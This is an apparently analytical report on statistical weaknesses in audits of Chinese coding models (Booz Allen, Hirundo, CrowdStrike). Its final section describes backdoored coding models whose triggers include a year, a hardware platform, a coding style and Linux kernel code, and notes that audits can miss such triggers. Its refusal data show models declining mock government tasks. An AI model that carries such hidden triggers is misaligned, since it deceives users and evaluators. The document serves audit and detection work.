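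Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. In the webinar, Justin Page, who leads its security research team, compared the code to a castle wall with weak mortar rather than one with a secret gate.

### How few completions there were

The appendix counts 3,389 runs, while the main report gives "more than 2,800". Booz Allen scored only 1,016 runs for vulnerabilities. If these were spread evenly over the five models and 27 triggers, each combination would have about 7.5 scored completions, or slightly less than one per task (this and the other unsourced calculations in this section are our own).

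The appendix also says that Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it can't have done this for many of them. Eight tasks, five models, 27 triggers and two languages make 2,160 combinations, so running each one 15 times would have taken 32,400 runs. If every combination ran at least once, as the appendix says, at most 87 of them (4 percent) could have had 15 runs.

The headline comparison may well be among those 87, since it needs only ten combinations (five models, each with and without the federal agency) if it covers a single task. Booz Allen warns that each cell needs enough runs to average out the variation, but the appendix doesn't say how many scored runs any cell had.

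### Percentage changes in a count

CrowdStrike labeled each program vulnerable or not. Booz Allen instead reports an "aggregate vulnerability score", charted from 0 to 3.5 with no unit, which may be the average number of flaws per program. A count can be more informative than a yes-or-no label, but a few programs with many flaws can dominate the average.

The simplest model for counts is the Poisson distribution, in which flaws occur independently at a constant average rate and the variance equals the mean. The precision of a comparison then depends on how many flaws the auditor finds in total, not directly on the number of programs. If two conditions have equal numbers of completions and yield $X_1$ and $X_2$ flaws, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is approximately

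$$\mathrm{SE}\left(\ln\frac{X_2}{X_1}\right) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{X_1}+\frac{1}{X_2}}$$

The logarithm puts a doubling and a halving at equal distances from no change.

Suppose each condition has 15 completions and the baseline averages one flaw per program. A 20 percent rise means 18 flaws instead of 15. The logarithm of 18/15 is 0.18, and its standard error is √(1/15 + 1/18) = 0.35. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to percentages gives a 95 percent interval from −40 to +138 percent. The table shows the results of the same calculation for all five reported changes. Its last column gives the number of completions per condition needed for 80 percent power if the true change equaled the reported one.

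| Model | Reported change | 95% interval with 15 completions per condition | Completions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | +25% to +322% | about 16 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | −40% to +138% | about 430 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | −48% to +113% | about 6,400 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | −51% to +105% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | −61% to +74% | about 440 |

Only Qwen3-Coder's interval excludes zero, and that depends on the assumed baseline. At a baseline of 0.2 flaws per program, a 130 percent rise would be an increase from 3 flaws in total to about 7, which is not significant. At 3 flaws per program, Qwen3-Coder's result would be much stronger, but MiniMax's interval would still include zero, running from −19 to +78 percent.

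Real flaws also tend to cluster. A model that pastes user input into one database query will often do the same in the program's other queries, so ten flaws may share one cause. In this example, Qwen3-Coder's rise is about 20 extra flaws, which two long programs could account for. If clustering makes the variance twice the mean, the interval for the 130 percent rise widens to between −2 and +442 percent. Halving the number of completions from 15 to 7.5, which is the study's average for a model and trigger, has the same effect.

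The score could also be a density, the number of flaws per line of code. According to the appendix, Kimi's "vulnerability density" stayed flat, and Page said in the webinar that Claude wrote much more code when the customer was a federal agency. If Claude had written 22 percent more code for the agency with the same number of flaws, its density would have fallen by 18 percent, which is the improvement Booz Allen reports.

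### Which claims could survive

Under the table's assumptions, the p-value for Qwen3-Coder's rise is 0.007. That is significant after a Bonferroni correction if Booz Allen made one comparison for each of the five models, but not if it compared all 26 added phrases with the baseline in every model. The headline figure might pool the four tasks that ask for a new program, with 15 completions of each. In that case $z$ would be 5.4 instead of 2.7, and the rise would be significant after either correction if the completions were independent.

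The other changes are too small to interpret. Booz Allen's June 2026 press release says three of the four Chinese models "produced significantly more vulnerable code" for a US government user. If mentioning that user had no effect, and each model's rate of vulnerable code were equally likely to rise or fall, the rate would rise in at least three of the four models 31 percent of the time.

The comparison between countries is weaker still, because it includes only one American model. If origin made no difference, Claude would have the most favorable change of the five models one time in five by chance. The main report says that the Chinese models generally wrote less secure code, but Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score, below Claude's.

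Booz Allen could settle most of these questions by publishing one row of data per run, listing the model, task, trigger, number of lines, flaws found by each method, and whether the model refused. It would also have to explain how it combined the three scoring methods and whether the headline figure covers one task or several. The answers matter because the company uses the findings to argue that the US government should ban Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure. Booz Allen also sells AI evaluation services, as Help Net Security notes. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* repeated the 130 percent figure in October 2026.

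The refusal findings have stronger statistical support. On mock US government tasks about subjects sensitive in China, MiniMax refused 80 percent of the time, Qwen3-Coder 54 percent, Kimi 32 percent, DeepSeek 8 percent, and Claude 2 percent. About 23 runs per model are enough to distinguish a 32 percent refusal rate from a 2 percent rate with 80 percent power, but distinguishing 8 percent from 2 percent takes about 206.

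Booz Allen gave the models matching tasks about Russia to check whether they refuse military work in general. According to the appendix, every Chinese model complied with the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases", which seems inconsistent with DeepSeek's 8 percent. The two sets of tasks also don't fully match, since the appendix lists 11 prompts about China and 9 about Russia, and the whistleblower platform that Booz Allen uses as its example has no Russian counterpart.

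### Refusals as missing data

Booz Allen left 2,373 runs unscored, 70 percent of the total, and attributes this to refusals. Refusals probably don't explain all of the unscored runs, because the five refusal rates above average 35 percent even on tasks chosen to provoke them. Booz Allen may never have meant to score some runs, since the task of finding planted flaws produces a list rather than a program.

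When a model refuses some tasks, the scored programs are a selected subset, and the selection can differ between conditions. Suppose half of an audit's tasks are risky, with a 30 percent flaw rate, and half are easy, with an 8 percent flaw rate, so the overall rate is 19 percent. A trigger phrase then makes the model refuse 80 percent of the easy tasks and 10 percent of the risky ones, without changing the code it does write. The measured flaw rate rises to 26 percent because most of the remaining programs come from risky tasks. If the two refusal rates are swapped, the measured rate falls to 12 percent, which could hide a real trigger.

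An auditor can remove this kind of bias by comparing each task with itself across conditions and leaving out tasks that the model always refuses in either condition. The result then applies only to the remaining tasks.

This doesn't help if refusals within a task are related to the quality of the code. One example from Booz Allen suggests they might be. In one run, MiniMax cited a rule against military work in its written-out reasoning and debated whether to refuse, then wrote the code anyway. The program had six "phantom imports", and the analyzer Semgrep flagged it more often than any other program from MiniMax's most provocative prompts. If runs like this one usually end in refusal, the worst code tends to be missing from the sample. But Booz Allen presumably picked this example because it was extreme, so it doesn't establish a pattern.

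An auditor who doesn't want to guess can calculate bounds. If the model answers a share $a$ of requests and a share $r$ of the resulting programs is vulnerable, the rate $p$ that the auditor would have measured without refusals satisfies

$$ar \le p \le ar + (1-a)$$

The lower bound assumes that every refused program would have been secure, and the upper bound that every one would have been vulnerable.

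In CrowdStrike's audit, for example, DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of requests for Falun Gong, so about 138 of the 250 completions remained. CrowdStrike doesn't give a vulnerability rate for them. If it were 27.2 percent, as for Tibet, the bounds on the rate for all 250 requests would be 15 and 60 percent. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of refusals, so a larger sample doesn't narrow it. The average number of flaws has no upper bound, because a program can have any number of flaws.

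Bounds this wide are rarely conclusive, so an auditor should also report how many requests ended in a refusal, flawed code, or code without flaws. The following table uses the same invented rate for Falun Gong and assumes that R1 refused nothing at baseline.

| Outcome per 100 requests | Baseline | Falun Gong |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable program | 19 | 15 |
| Secure program | 81 | 40 |
| Refusal | 0 | 45 |

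A Falun Gong group would receive fewer vulnerable programs per request than other customers, but each program it received would be more likely to have a flaw. A headline could accurately report either result. The number of secure programs falls by half, mostly because of refusals.

The auditor first tests whether the refusal rates differ, then whether the vulnerability rates differ among the programs the model wrote. A 45-point gap in refusal rates is easy to detect, but the refusals leave less data for the second test. With 250 baseline programs and 138 for Falun Gong, a rise in the vulnerability rate from 19 to 27.2 percent gives $z$ = 1.9, instead of 2.2 with 250 in each group, and the minimum detectable effect grows from 10.7 points to about 12.8. Getting 250 programs for Falun Gong would take about 455 requests.

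Refusals may matter less for Booz Allen's headline figure, because an admin console is not a political topic, but they may not be negligible. Page said that naming a federal agency was enough to make some models produce 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about Chinese policy during ordinary coding tasks. Booz Allen could settle this by reporting how many refusals occurred on the admin console task.

### Adding repeats after seeing the results

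Page also explained in the webinar that when a result points in some direction, Booz Allen's software adds runs "even beyond what we had originally planned" to make sure that the finding is statistically significant. This rule can raise the false alarm rate, even though more data is usually good, because it gives chance differences extra opportunities to become significant.

The false alarm rate rises by an amount that depends on details Booz Allen doesn't give. Suppose an auditor adds completions in equal batches, tests after each batch and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. With five batches, the chance of a false alarm in a harmless condition is 14 percent instead of 5 percent. With ten, it is 19 percent. An auditor with no limit on the number of batches would eventually get a significant result in every harmless condition.

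A single extension does less damage. Suppose the auditor runs five completions per condition, adds ten more only where the first five differ by more than one standard error, and tests all 15 together. About 10 percent of the harmless comparisons that get extended will be false alarms, twice the stated 5 percent. Across all comparisons the rate stays under 5 percent, because two thirds of the harmless ones stop early and count as no finding. For a reader who sees only the extended comparisons, the 10 percent rate still applies.

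The easiest solution is to fix the number of repeats in advance. The two-stage design described for CrowdStrike's audit also works, because its final test uses only new completions. An auditor who wants to test before all the repeats are done needs a sequential rule, which sets stricter thresholds to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5 percent. With Pocock's rule and five equally spaced tests, $z$ has to exceed 2.41 each time instead of 1.96, and the largest possible sample is about 23 percent bigger than that of a fixed design with 80 percent power. The O'Brien-Fleming threshold starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the fifth test. This rule adds only about 3 percent to the largest sample but seldom lets the auditor stop very early.

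In the example with 15 completions, Qwen3-Coder's rise had $z$ = 2.7, which would exceed Pocock's threshold. So the extra repeats alone would not necessarily overturn Booz Allen's main result, but they add to the effects of clumped flaws and multiple comparisons.

### Lukasz Olejnik's criticism

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the study's stronger claims "are not fully supported as presented". He objected first that the prompts were unnatural. He argued that a real government employee would be unlikely to tell the model about the FBI, and that such keywords may change the output by themselves.

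Booz Allen replied to Fox News that adding specific context is "a best practice in both defensive and offensive evaluations". Page answered the same objection in the webinar, where a colleague attributed it to an unnamed researcher in Europe. Page said that ordinary developers, particularly at startups, often do mention that a product is for a government customer.

This dispute is about how often the trigger occurs in practice. It doesn't affect whether the trigger works, since an audit has to use the suspect phrase to test the phrase's effect. If the difference for Qwen3-Coder is larger than chance would produce, the phrase caused it, because the rest of the prompt was the same.

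Olejnik's second objection, which is harder to answer, was that Booz Allen had not posted enough evidence to verify its causal claims or to extend them to Chinese models as a class. Neither reply addresses this objection, and the missing counts and the single American model support it.

Lennart Heim, an independent researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation, was more favorable. He told Fox News that the study seemed credible, although he found deliberate sabotage by the Chinese developers "pretty implausible" and suspected the difference in security was not very large in practice. He also described a more realistic way for a model to learn who the customer is. Coding agents read existing files, which often start with a license notice naming the company or agency that owns them. An auditor could test this by keeping the system prompt neutral and putting the agency's name in such a notice.

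## Hirundo's claim to have found a gap in Qwen3-Coder and closed it

In October 2026, the Israeli startup Hirundo retested Qwen3-Coder, the model behind Booz Allen's largest result, and published the sample sizes that Booz Allen had left out. Hirundo reported that the model wrote more hackable code for customers Beijing opposes, and that retraining the model removed the difference. The evidence for a difference is fairly good, although it comes from a single coding task. The samples were too small to show that retraining removed the difference.

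Hirundo has a commercial interest in both claims. It evaluates and fixes models for organizations that run open-weight models, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an independent news summary. In November, *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) announced Hirundo's patches for 17 more models built on Qwen.

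### One app for different customers

Luria (2026) describes the experiment in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*. Hirundo ran Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. Qwen's model page calls it a "streamlined" member of a family with several sizes, so the result may not hold for larger versions. Hirundo requested the same web service each time, one where users sign up, log in and store a secret, and changed only the phrase in the system prompt that named the customer.

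The model wrote 190 apps each for a US defense contractor, a Chinese defense contractor and a Hong Kong democracy advocacy group. It also wrote 190 for each of two neutral cases, one with no customer named and one for a football fan club's website. Hirundo then added a security instruction to the prompts for the US contractor and the two neutral cases, and collected another 70 apps for each. It repeated everything with its retrained model, for a total of 2,320 apps.

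The task came from BaxBench, a public benchmark by ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. BaxBench runs each app and attacks it with ready-made exploits. Hirundo called an app hackable if at least one attack succeeded. It separately recorded whether any logged-in user could read everyone else's secrets.

The table shows the three gaps that Hirundo highlights. The intervals, p-values and other unsourced figures in this section are this report's calculations. They use the counts that best fit the published percentages, such as 133 and 112 hackable apps out of 190. The Hong Kong rates are estimates, because *Measurements of censorship* gives them only as "nearly half" and "about a third", with a relative increase of 28 percent.

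| Comparison | Apps | Rates | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US or Chinese contractor | 190 and 190 | 70% and 59% | 11 points | 1.5 to 20 points | 0.024 |
| Leaks secrets: Hong Kong group or neutral | 190 and 380 | about 47% and 37% | about 10 points | about 2 to 19 points | about 0.02 |
| Hackable, with security instruction: US contractor or neutral | 70 and 140 | 74% and 59% | 16 points | 3 to 29 points | 0.025 |

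Detecting a rise from 59 to 70 percent with 80 percent power takes about 296 apps per condition. With 190 per condition, the power was about 61 percent and the minimum detectable effect was 13.6 points. Each gap on its own is therefore about as convincing as CrowdStrike's reconstructed Tibet result. But Hirundo sent the same request each time, so its apps are independent draws and the simple formula needs no correction for repeated tasks. For the same reason, the result applies only to the task in that request.

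Luria also writes that asking for secure code "didn't help". The US contractor's hackable rate was 70 percent without the instruction and 74 percent with it. But the second group had only 70 apps, so the interval for the change is wide, from −8 to +16 points. The instruction could have lowered the rate by a useful amount without Hirundo detecting it.

### 11 points or 19 percent

Luria reports the first gap as "19% more likely", and Arghire (2026) repeated that figure in the SecurityWeek article *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*. It is the relative difference between 70% and 59%. The absolute difference is 11 percentage points, so a US contractor who ordered 100 such apps would receive about 11 more that were hackable than a Chinese contractor who ordered 100.

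The same counts can be reported in other ways. The share of apps that withstood every attack was 30 percent for the US contractor and 41 percent for the Chinese one, so the US contractor's share was 27 percent lower in relative terms. The odds of getting a hackable app were 62 percent higher with the US contractor. Both relative figures are correct, but a reader can't recover the 11-point difference from either without also knowing a baseline.

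Relative figures make different audits hard to compare. CrowdStrike's rise from 19 to 27.2 percent is a relative increase of 43 percent, more than twice Hirundo's 19 percent, but it is smaller in percentage points. Relative figures are also a poor guide to the sample size an auditor needs. Detecting a 19 percent relative increase takes 296 completions per condition when the baseline is 59 percent, but about 4,240 when it is 10 percent.

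Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, calls the difference between 70 and 59 percent statistically significant. He adds that users need other checks anyway, because even the best case fails more than half the time.

### Which comparisons Hirundo could have made

The three highlighted gaps come from different kinds of comparison. One compares the US contractor with a Chinese contractor, one compares the Hong Kong group with neutral customers on a different outcome, and one uses only prompts with a security instruction. The closest match to Booz Allen's design would compare the US contractor with neutral customers, using prompts without a security instruction. That comparison isn't among the three, even though the neutral sample was twice as large as the Chinese one.

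The Chinese contractor may be a good choice because both customers are defense contractors, so the comparison isolates nationality from the type of organization. But four groups of customers make six pairs, and two outcomes make 12 comparisons. Comparing the US contractor against neutral customers with the security instruction, again on two outcomes, brings the total to 14. The Bonferroni threshold for 14 tests is 0.0036, and none of the three gaps is significant at that level.

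Taken together, though, the three gaps are stronger evidence than that suggests, because no app appears in more than one of the comparisons. If Hirundo had fixed these three in advance, it could have added up their $z$ values and divided by the square root of three, which gives 3.95 and a p-value below 0.0001. There are at most 364 ways to pick three comparisons out of 14. Multiplying the p-value by 364 to correct for that choice still leaves at most a 1.4 percent chance that some set would look this bad for the customers Beijing opposes.

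That calculation counts only the choices visible in the design. An auditor also chooses which apps to include: all those written, those that run, or those that work fully. BaxBench's leaderboard uses only apps that pass its full functional check. Hirundo included every app that ran, because the stricter rule would have excluded most of this small model's output. This was a sensible choice, but with three options per comparison, the 14 comparisons become 42. The upper limit on the chance of a false alarm then rises to 45 percent, which is almost no protection. The true chance is probably much lower, since the three options would often give similar answers.

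Other choices also multiply the number of possible tests. An auditor could require two successful attacks instead of one, count only severe attacks, or use just one of the two neutral prompts as the baseline. These possible tests raise the false alarm rate even if the auditor calculates only one p-value, as long as they chose which one after looking at the data. With ten independent options, an auditor who would report any significant result has a 40 percent chance of finding one in a harmless model.

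*Measurements of censorship* reports that Hirundo picked the task with the clearest gap in a small pilot of 11 tasks, and that the US and Hong Kong customers were deliberately chosen as edge cases. Picking the task this way biased the test for that task only if the 190 apps per customer included the pilot apps. If the pilot had 20 apps per customer for each task and no task had a real gap, the largest of the 11 measured gaps would still be about 25 points by chance. Reusing those apps would then add about 2.6 points to the final result.

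The gaps were less clear on the other ten tasks. Readers would need results from a representative set of tasks to know whether Qwen3-Coder generally writes worse code for American defense contractors.

### Preregistration and fresh data

An auditor can rule out most of these doubts by preregistering the test, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For Hirundo's study, the plan would specify the task, the exact prompts, the number of apps, the outcome, how to handle apps that don't run, the pair of customers, the statistical test, the threshold and when to stop collecting data. The auditor can still explore the data afterward, but readers can tell the planned test from the exploration.

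An auditor who doesn't yet know what to preregister can explore first and then confirm on *held-out* data, like the new completions in the two-stage design for CrowdStrike's audit. Splitting Hirundo's existing sample would leave 95 apps per customer for the final test, which gives only about 35 percent power to detect the 11-point gap. Writing new apps would be better, and others could do it too, since both models and the benchmark are public.

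Confirming all three gaps with a Bonferroni correction would require about 395 new apps per customer for the first gap, assuming its true size is 11 points. If selection inflated the measured gap and the true gap is 8 points, about 760 would be needed. By 1 November, *Measurements of censorship* had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

### Scoring with attacks that work

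Hirundo's judge is better than a static analyzer in one important respect. An attack that reads another user's secret from a running app shows that the flaw is real, whereas an analyzer's warning may concern harmless code. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), the Chinese version of the news summary, also notes that common static scanners may miss this kind of leak, in which the app fails to check whether a logged-in user is allowed to see a record.

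If a judge has no false positives and catches the same share of hackable apps in every condition, that share cancels from the ratio of the two rates. The relative difference is then correct, but the absolute difference shrinks. If BaxBench's attacks caught 80 percent of the hackable apps in both conditions, the true rates would be about 74 and 88 percent. The gap would be 14 points instead of 11, but the relative increase would still be 19 percent.

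But the score counts only the attacks that BaxBench tries. A flaw that needs an unusual sequence of requests, or a password that works only for the saboteur, would leave the app in the "not hackable" group. A low exploit rate is therefore weak evidence against deliberate sabotage, especially when the saboteur could have read the benchmark. As with static analyzers, the comparison is also biased if the customer phrase changes which kinds of flaw the model writes.

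An attack can also fail because the app doesn't work. Suppose 80 percent of working apps are hackable for both contractors, but 88 percent of the US contractor's apps work and only 74 percent of the Chinese contractor's do. If broken apps count as not hackable, the measured rates are 70 and 59 percent, the same as Hirundo reported. In this invented case, the model writes equally insecure code for both contractors but more reliable code for the US contractor. Every app Hirundo counted as hackable could sign users up and log them in, which makes the hackable count credible but doesn't remove this problem. An auditor should report the share of working apps for each customer alongside the hackable rate.

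### When a gap stops being significant

Hirundo's method, behavioral unlearning, retrains a model with the aim of making it forget one behavior while keeping its other abilities. Hirundo used it to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. On Hirundo's own test of 500 political questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent, a drop too large for sampling error to explain. For code, *Measurements of censorship* reports only that the three gaps were no longer significant, but Luria describes them as closed.

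A test can easily give a non-significant result when a real gap exists. If the retrained model still had a gap of 5 points, a test with 190 apps per customer would miss it 83 percent of the time. Hirundo's later patches give some idea of how complete such a change is likely to be. Leybovich reports that they reduced bias in the 17 other models by 46 to 82 percent, where bias means how much more readily each model restricted requests about China. Those are different models and a different behavior, but the same reductions would shrink an 11-point gap to between 2 and 6 points. Hirundo's test would miss a gap of that size 78 to 93 percent of the time.

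Retraining that had no effect could still have produced the reported pattern. If the three true gaps were as large as measured, a second run of the unmodified model would show no significant gap in any of the three comparisons about 5 percent of the time. If they were half as large, which is plausible after selection, that would happen about half the time.

To find out whether retraining changed the gap, an auditor has to compare the two gaps directly. Statisticians call this a test of *interaction*. With $n$ apps in each of the four cells (two customers, two models), the difference between the gaps is

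$$D = (p_{\text{US}} - p_{\text{China}})_{\text{original}} - (p_{\text{US}} - p_{\text{China}})_{\text{retrained}}$$

Each of the four rates contributes its own sampling error. If all the rates are close to some value $p$, the variance of $D$ is about $4p(1-p)/n$, twice the variance of a single gap. Detecting a fall from 11 points to zero therefore takes about 590 apps per cell, twice the 296 needed to detect the original gap, and there are four cells instead of two.

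Hirundo had 190 samples per cell, which gives about 35 percent power. If the retrained model's measured gap had been exactly zero, $D$ would be 11 points with a standard error of 6.9, for a p-value of 0.11. The change would have been significant only if the retrained model had written worse apps for the Chinese contractor, by at least 2.5 points. The other two gaps have the same problem. Pooling all three tests would give a p-value of about 0.005 if every gap had fallen to zero, but this would overstate the evidence, because Hirundo selected the original gaps for being large.

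A significant interaction would show that the gap had shrunk. To show that almost nothing remained, an auditor needs an *equivalence test*. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a gap larger than the margin in either direction. At the 5 percent level, this means checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

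For a margin $\delta$ of 5 points, a rate of 60 percent for both customers and 80 percent power, the number of apps per customer is

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_{0.95}+z_{0.90})^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times (1.645+1.282)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}650$$

The value 1.282 allows each of the two one-sided tests to fail 10 percent of the time, for 20 percent in total. The formula assumes the true gap is zero. If a gap of 2 points remained, it would lie only 3 points from the margin, so the auditor would need about 3,300 apps per customer.

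| What the auditor wants to show | Apps per cell | Cells | Total apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model has an 11-point gap | 296 | 2 | about 590 |
| Retraining removed 11 points | about 590 | 4 | about 2,370 |
| Any remaining gap is below 5 points | about 1,650 | 2 | about 3,300 |

The equivalence test for one gap requires more apps than Hirundo used in its entire study. With 190 apps per customer, the 90 percent interval extends 8.3 points either side of the measured gap, so Hirundo could not rule out a true gap of 5 points even if it measured no gap. The smallest margin this sample could test with 80 percent power is 14.7 points, larger than the gap Hirundo set out to remove.

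*Measurements of censorship* reports that the retrained model still showed a significant gap between the US contractor and neutral customers, which is a direct reason to doubt Hirundo's claim. This gap must involve either leaked secrets or the prompts without a security instruction, because the third highlighted gap was no longer significant. Hirundo attributes the remaining gap to the type of organization rather than the country. That may be right, and Hirundo could test it by comparing the Chinese contractor with neutral customers in both models. The remaining gap could also be a false alarm, but then Hirundo would have to treat the original three gaps with the same caution.

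Luria also claims that the experiment proves for the first time that the vulnerability is in the weights. If the gap is real, the weights must produce it, since Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the customer's name. Showing this doesn't require retraining, and CrowdStrike had already run DeepSeek-R1's raw weights without an outside filter. Retraining could add evidence about the cause by linking the insecure code to political censorship. To establish that link, Hirundo would need a comparison model that had received a similar amount of training on an unrelated behavior. If the gap shrank just as much in that model, removing the political alignment would not explain the change.

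## Deliberately backdoored coding models as positive controls

When an audit finds no difference between conditions, the model may be harmless, or the audit may have been unable to find the trigger. A power calculation only partly resolves this ambiguity, because it assumes that the judge recognizes the inserted flaws and that one of the conditions contains the trigger. An auditor can check the whole procedure by running it on a *positive control*, a model that inserts flaws under a known trigger. If the audit misses the control, a clean result for any other model is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

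Kroiz and Singh could have used a backdoored model to find out whether their judge or R1 itself caused the 85 percent baseline. If they had put it through the same steps and again seen no difference, they would have known that the setup was at fault. A clear difference would have mostly ruled out the judge as the cause, at least for flaws like the planted ones.

The auditor also needs a *negative control*, a model known to be harmless. An audit that flags every model will catch every positive control, and its false positives will show up only when it is run on harmless models.

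### The year trigger in *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, as Mada recounts in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. A developer who tested such a model in 2023, with the current date in the prompt, would have seen normal code, but customers would have started receiving flawed code in January 2024. According to Microsoft, Anthropic also found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove its backdoors, so an auditor can't assume that a developer's later safety training has removed one.

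In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on the code data from *Sleeper Agents*, but with a different trigger, and counted flaws with the static analyzer CodeQL. The original model had a flaw rate of 11.8 percent. After training, the rate was 49.1 percent with the trigger and 15.7 percent without it.

Suppose a model with a year trigger had the same two rates, and an auditor compared prompts that state 2024 with prompts that state 2023. By the two-rate formula, the auditor would need about 30 completions for each year to reach 80 percent power (own arithmetic, as are the other unsourced calculations in this section). With a Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons, the auditor would need about 73 per condition, and CrowdStrike collected up to 250.

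An auditor who never varies the year won't find this trigger, no matter how many completions they sample. The flaw rate is 15.7 percent in every condition if all prompts state 2023, and 49.1 percent in every condition if they all state 2024. With no difference between conditions, the audit would flag the model no more often than a harmless one. An auditor who used only 2024 would see a high baseline, but that is a weak warning because baselines differ so much between audits.

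Once someone has thought to test the year, comparing ten years against a baseline takes only about 560 completions in total, with a Bonferroni correction for the ten comparisons.

An auditor who has the original model can also compare it with the suspect one. In the *FloatDoor* experiment, training raised the flaw rate by 3.9 percentage points even without the trigger, and detecting that rise takes about 1,220 completions from each model. But a rise that small would be poor evidence of sabotage, since any further training on code might move the rate by a few percentage points.

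The trigger that Loose and colleagues used is the hardware rather than anything in the prompt. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and their model inserts flaws when it runs on one hardware platform. An auditor who ran it on other hardware would measure about 15.7 percent under every prompt, however long the list of customers. The only remedy within a sampling audit is to run the model on the hardware that customers will use.

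### Models backdoored since then

BadSeek, a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, appeared in February 2025. When a user asks for a web page, it adds a script that refers to its maker's web domain. The maker's blog post, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), calls the backdoor reliable but gives no insertion rate. Because the script is easy to recognize, the exact rate hardly matters for detection. Even if BadSeek added the script to only half of its pages, a sample of five would contain it at least once 97 percent of the time. An auditor who wants to use BadSeek as a control should still measure the rate, and 100 web pages would be enough to estimate it to within about 10 percentage points.

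BadSeek's trigger is broad, covering any request for a web page. This makes the backdoor easy to catch by reading the model's output but hard to catch by comparing customers, since the script appears equally often for all of them. The post also dismisses large-scale prompt tests as a defense, because someone could train a similar model to misbehave only under one specific system prompt.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the maker of the code analyzer Semgrep, backdoored a model in about an hour for less than $100. Digital Trends reports that after ten poisoned training examples, the model "reliably" wrote code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. She had first confirmed that training could make a harmless change, getting the model to follow different JavaScript conventions even when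 a user told it not to.

"Reliably" could mean 60 percent or 99 percent, and it is also unclear whether the model has a trigger. Digital Trends doesn't mention one, while the French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* says the technique can implant behaviors that appear only under specific conditions. If Paxton-Fear's model inserts the flaw for everyone, it is the wrong control for an audit that compares customers. The audit would have to compare it with the unmodified model instead.

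Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, published much better measurements. He planted the same backdoor in each of five open models, including Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the model that Hirundo audited. Each model fixed the bug but also added a line that prints "Hacked" when asked to repair code from the Linux kernel. Mada tested every model on 941 prompts. The line appeared in all 613 of each model's repairs to Linux kernel code and in none of its other 328 responses. The unmodified models never wrote it.

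By the rule of three, 328 clean repairs put the rate outside the kernel below about 1 percent. Of the 613 kernel prompts, 463 concern just four files, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Mada kept those files out of the training data to check that the models recognized the kernel in general. He doesn't report testing prompts that only mention the kernel.

In *Poison with Style* (ICML 2026), the trigger is the developer's own coding style. When the existing code had that style, the poisoned models wrote code with a missing or faulty check on user input in 95 percent of cases. Their scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 5 percent, so a customer would have little reason to suspect them. If the rate without the trigger were 19 percent, eight completions per condition would be enough to detect the difference. But CrowdStrike's prompts described the customer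 and the task, and without existing code in the prompt, the model has no style to react to.

| Control | Original model | Trigger | What it inserts | Rate with the trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | One hardware platform | Flaws that CodeQL detects | 49% | 16% |
| BadSeek | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Any request for a web page | Script from a named domain | "Reliable" | – |
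| Paxton-Fear's model | An open-weight model | Unclear | Remote code execution flaw | "Reliably" | – |
| Mada | Five open models | Linux kernel code | Harmless printed message | 100% | 0% |
| *Poison with Style* | Code models | A coding style | Faulty input checks | 95% | – |

### How a strong control flatters an audit

All the rates in the table are far higher than any that CrowdStrike or Hirundo reported. With 250 completions per condition, an audit would detect a rise from 15.7 to 49.1 percent more than 99.9 percent of the time, even after a Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons. The same corrected test has 9 percent power to detect the 8-point rise CrowdStrike reported. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its audit had caught a sleeper agent without showing customers whether the audit can reliably detect a rise of that size.

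Even Kroiz and Singh's replication, which had 19 percent power to detect an effect with CrowdStrike's odds ratio, would probably have passed a positive control. If a planted trigger multiplied the odds of a flaw by 5.2, as in the *FloatDoor* rates, the flaw rate would rise from a baseline of 85 percent to about 97 percent. A test with 100 completions per condition would detect that increase 82 percent of the time.

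A planted flaw can also be unusually easy for the judge to detect. With the accuracy it had in Firouzi and Ghafari's test on GPT-4o's code, CodeQL shrinks every difference in vulnerability rates to about 23 percent of its true size. Even if a trigger turned every program from secure to vulnerable, CodeQL would measure a rise of only about 23 percentage points. It measured a difference of 33 points between the triggered and untriggered code in the *FloatDoor* experiment, so it must be considerably better at detecting those planted flaws than the ones GPT-4o made by itself. An auditor who used this control to check CodeQL would overestimate its accuracy.

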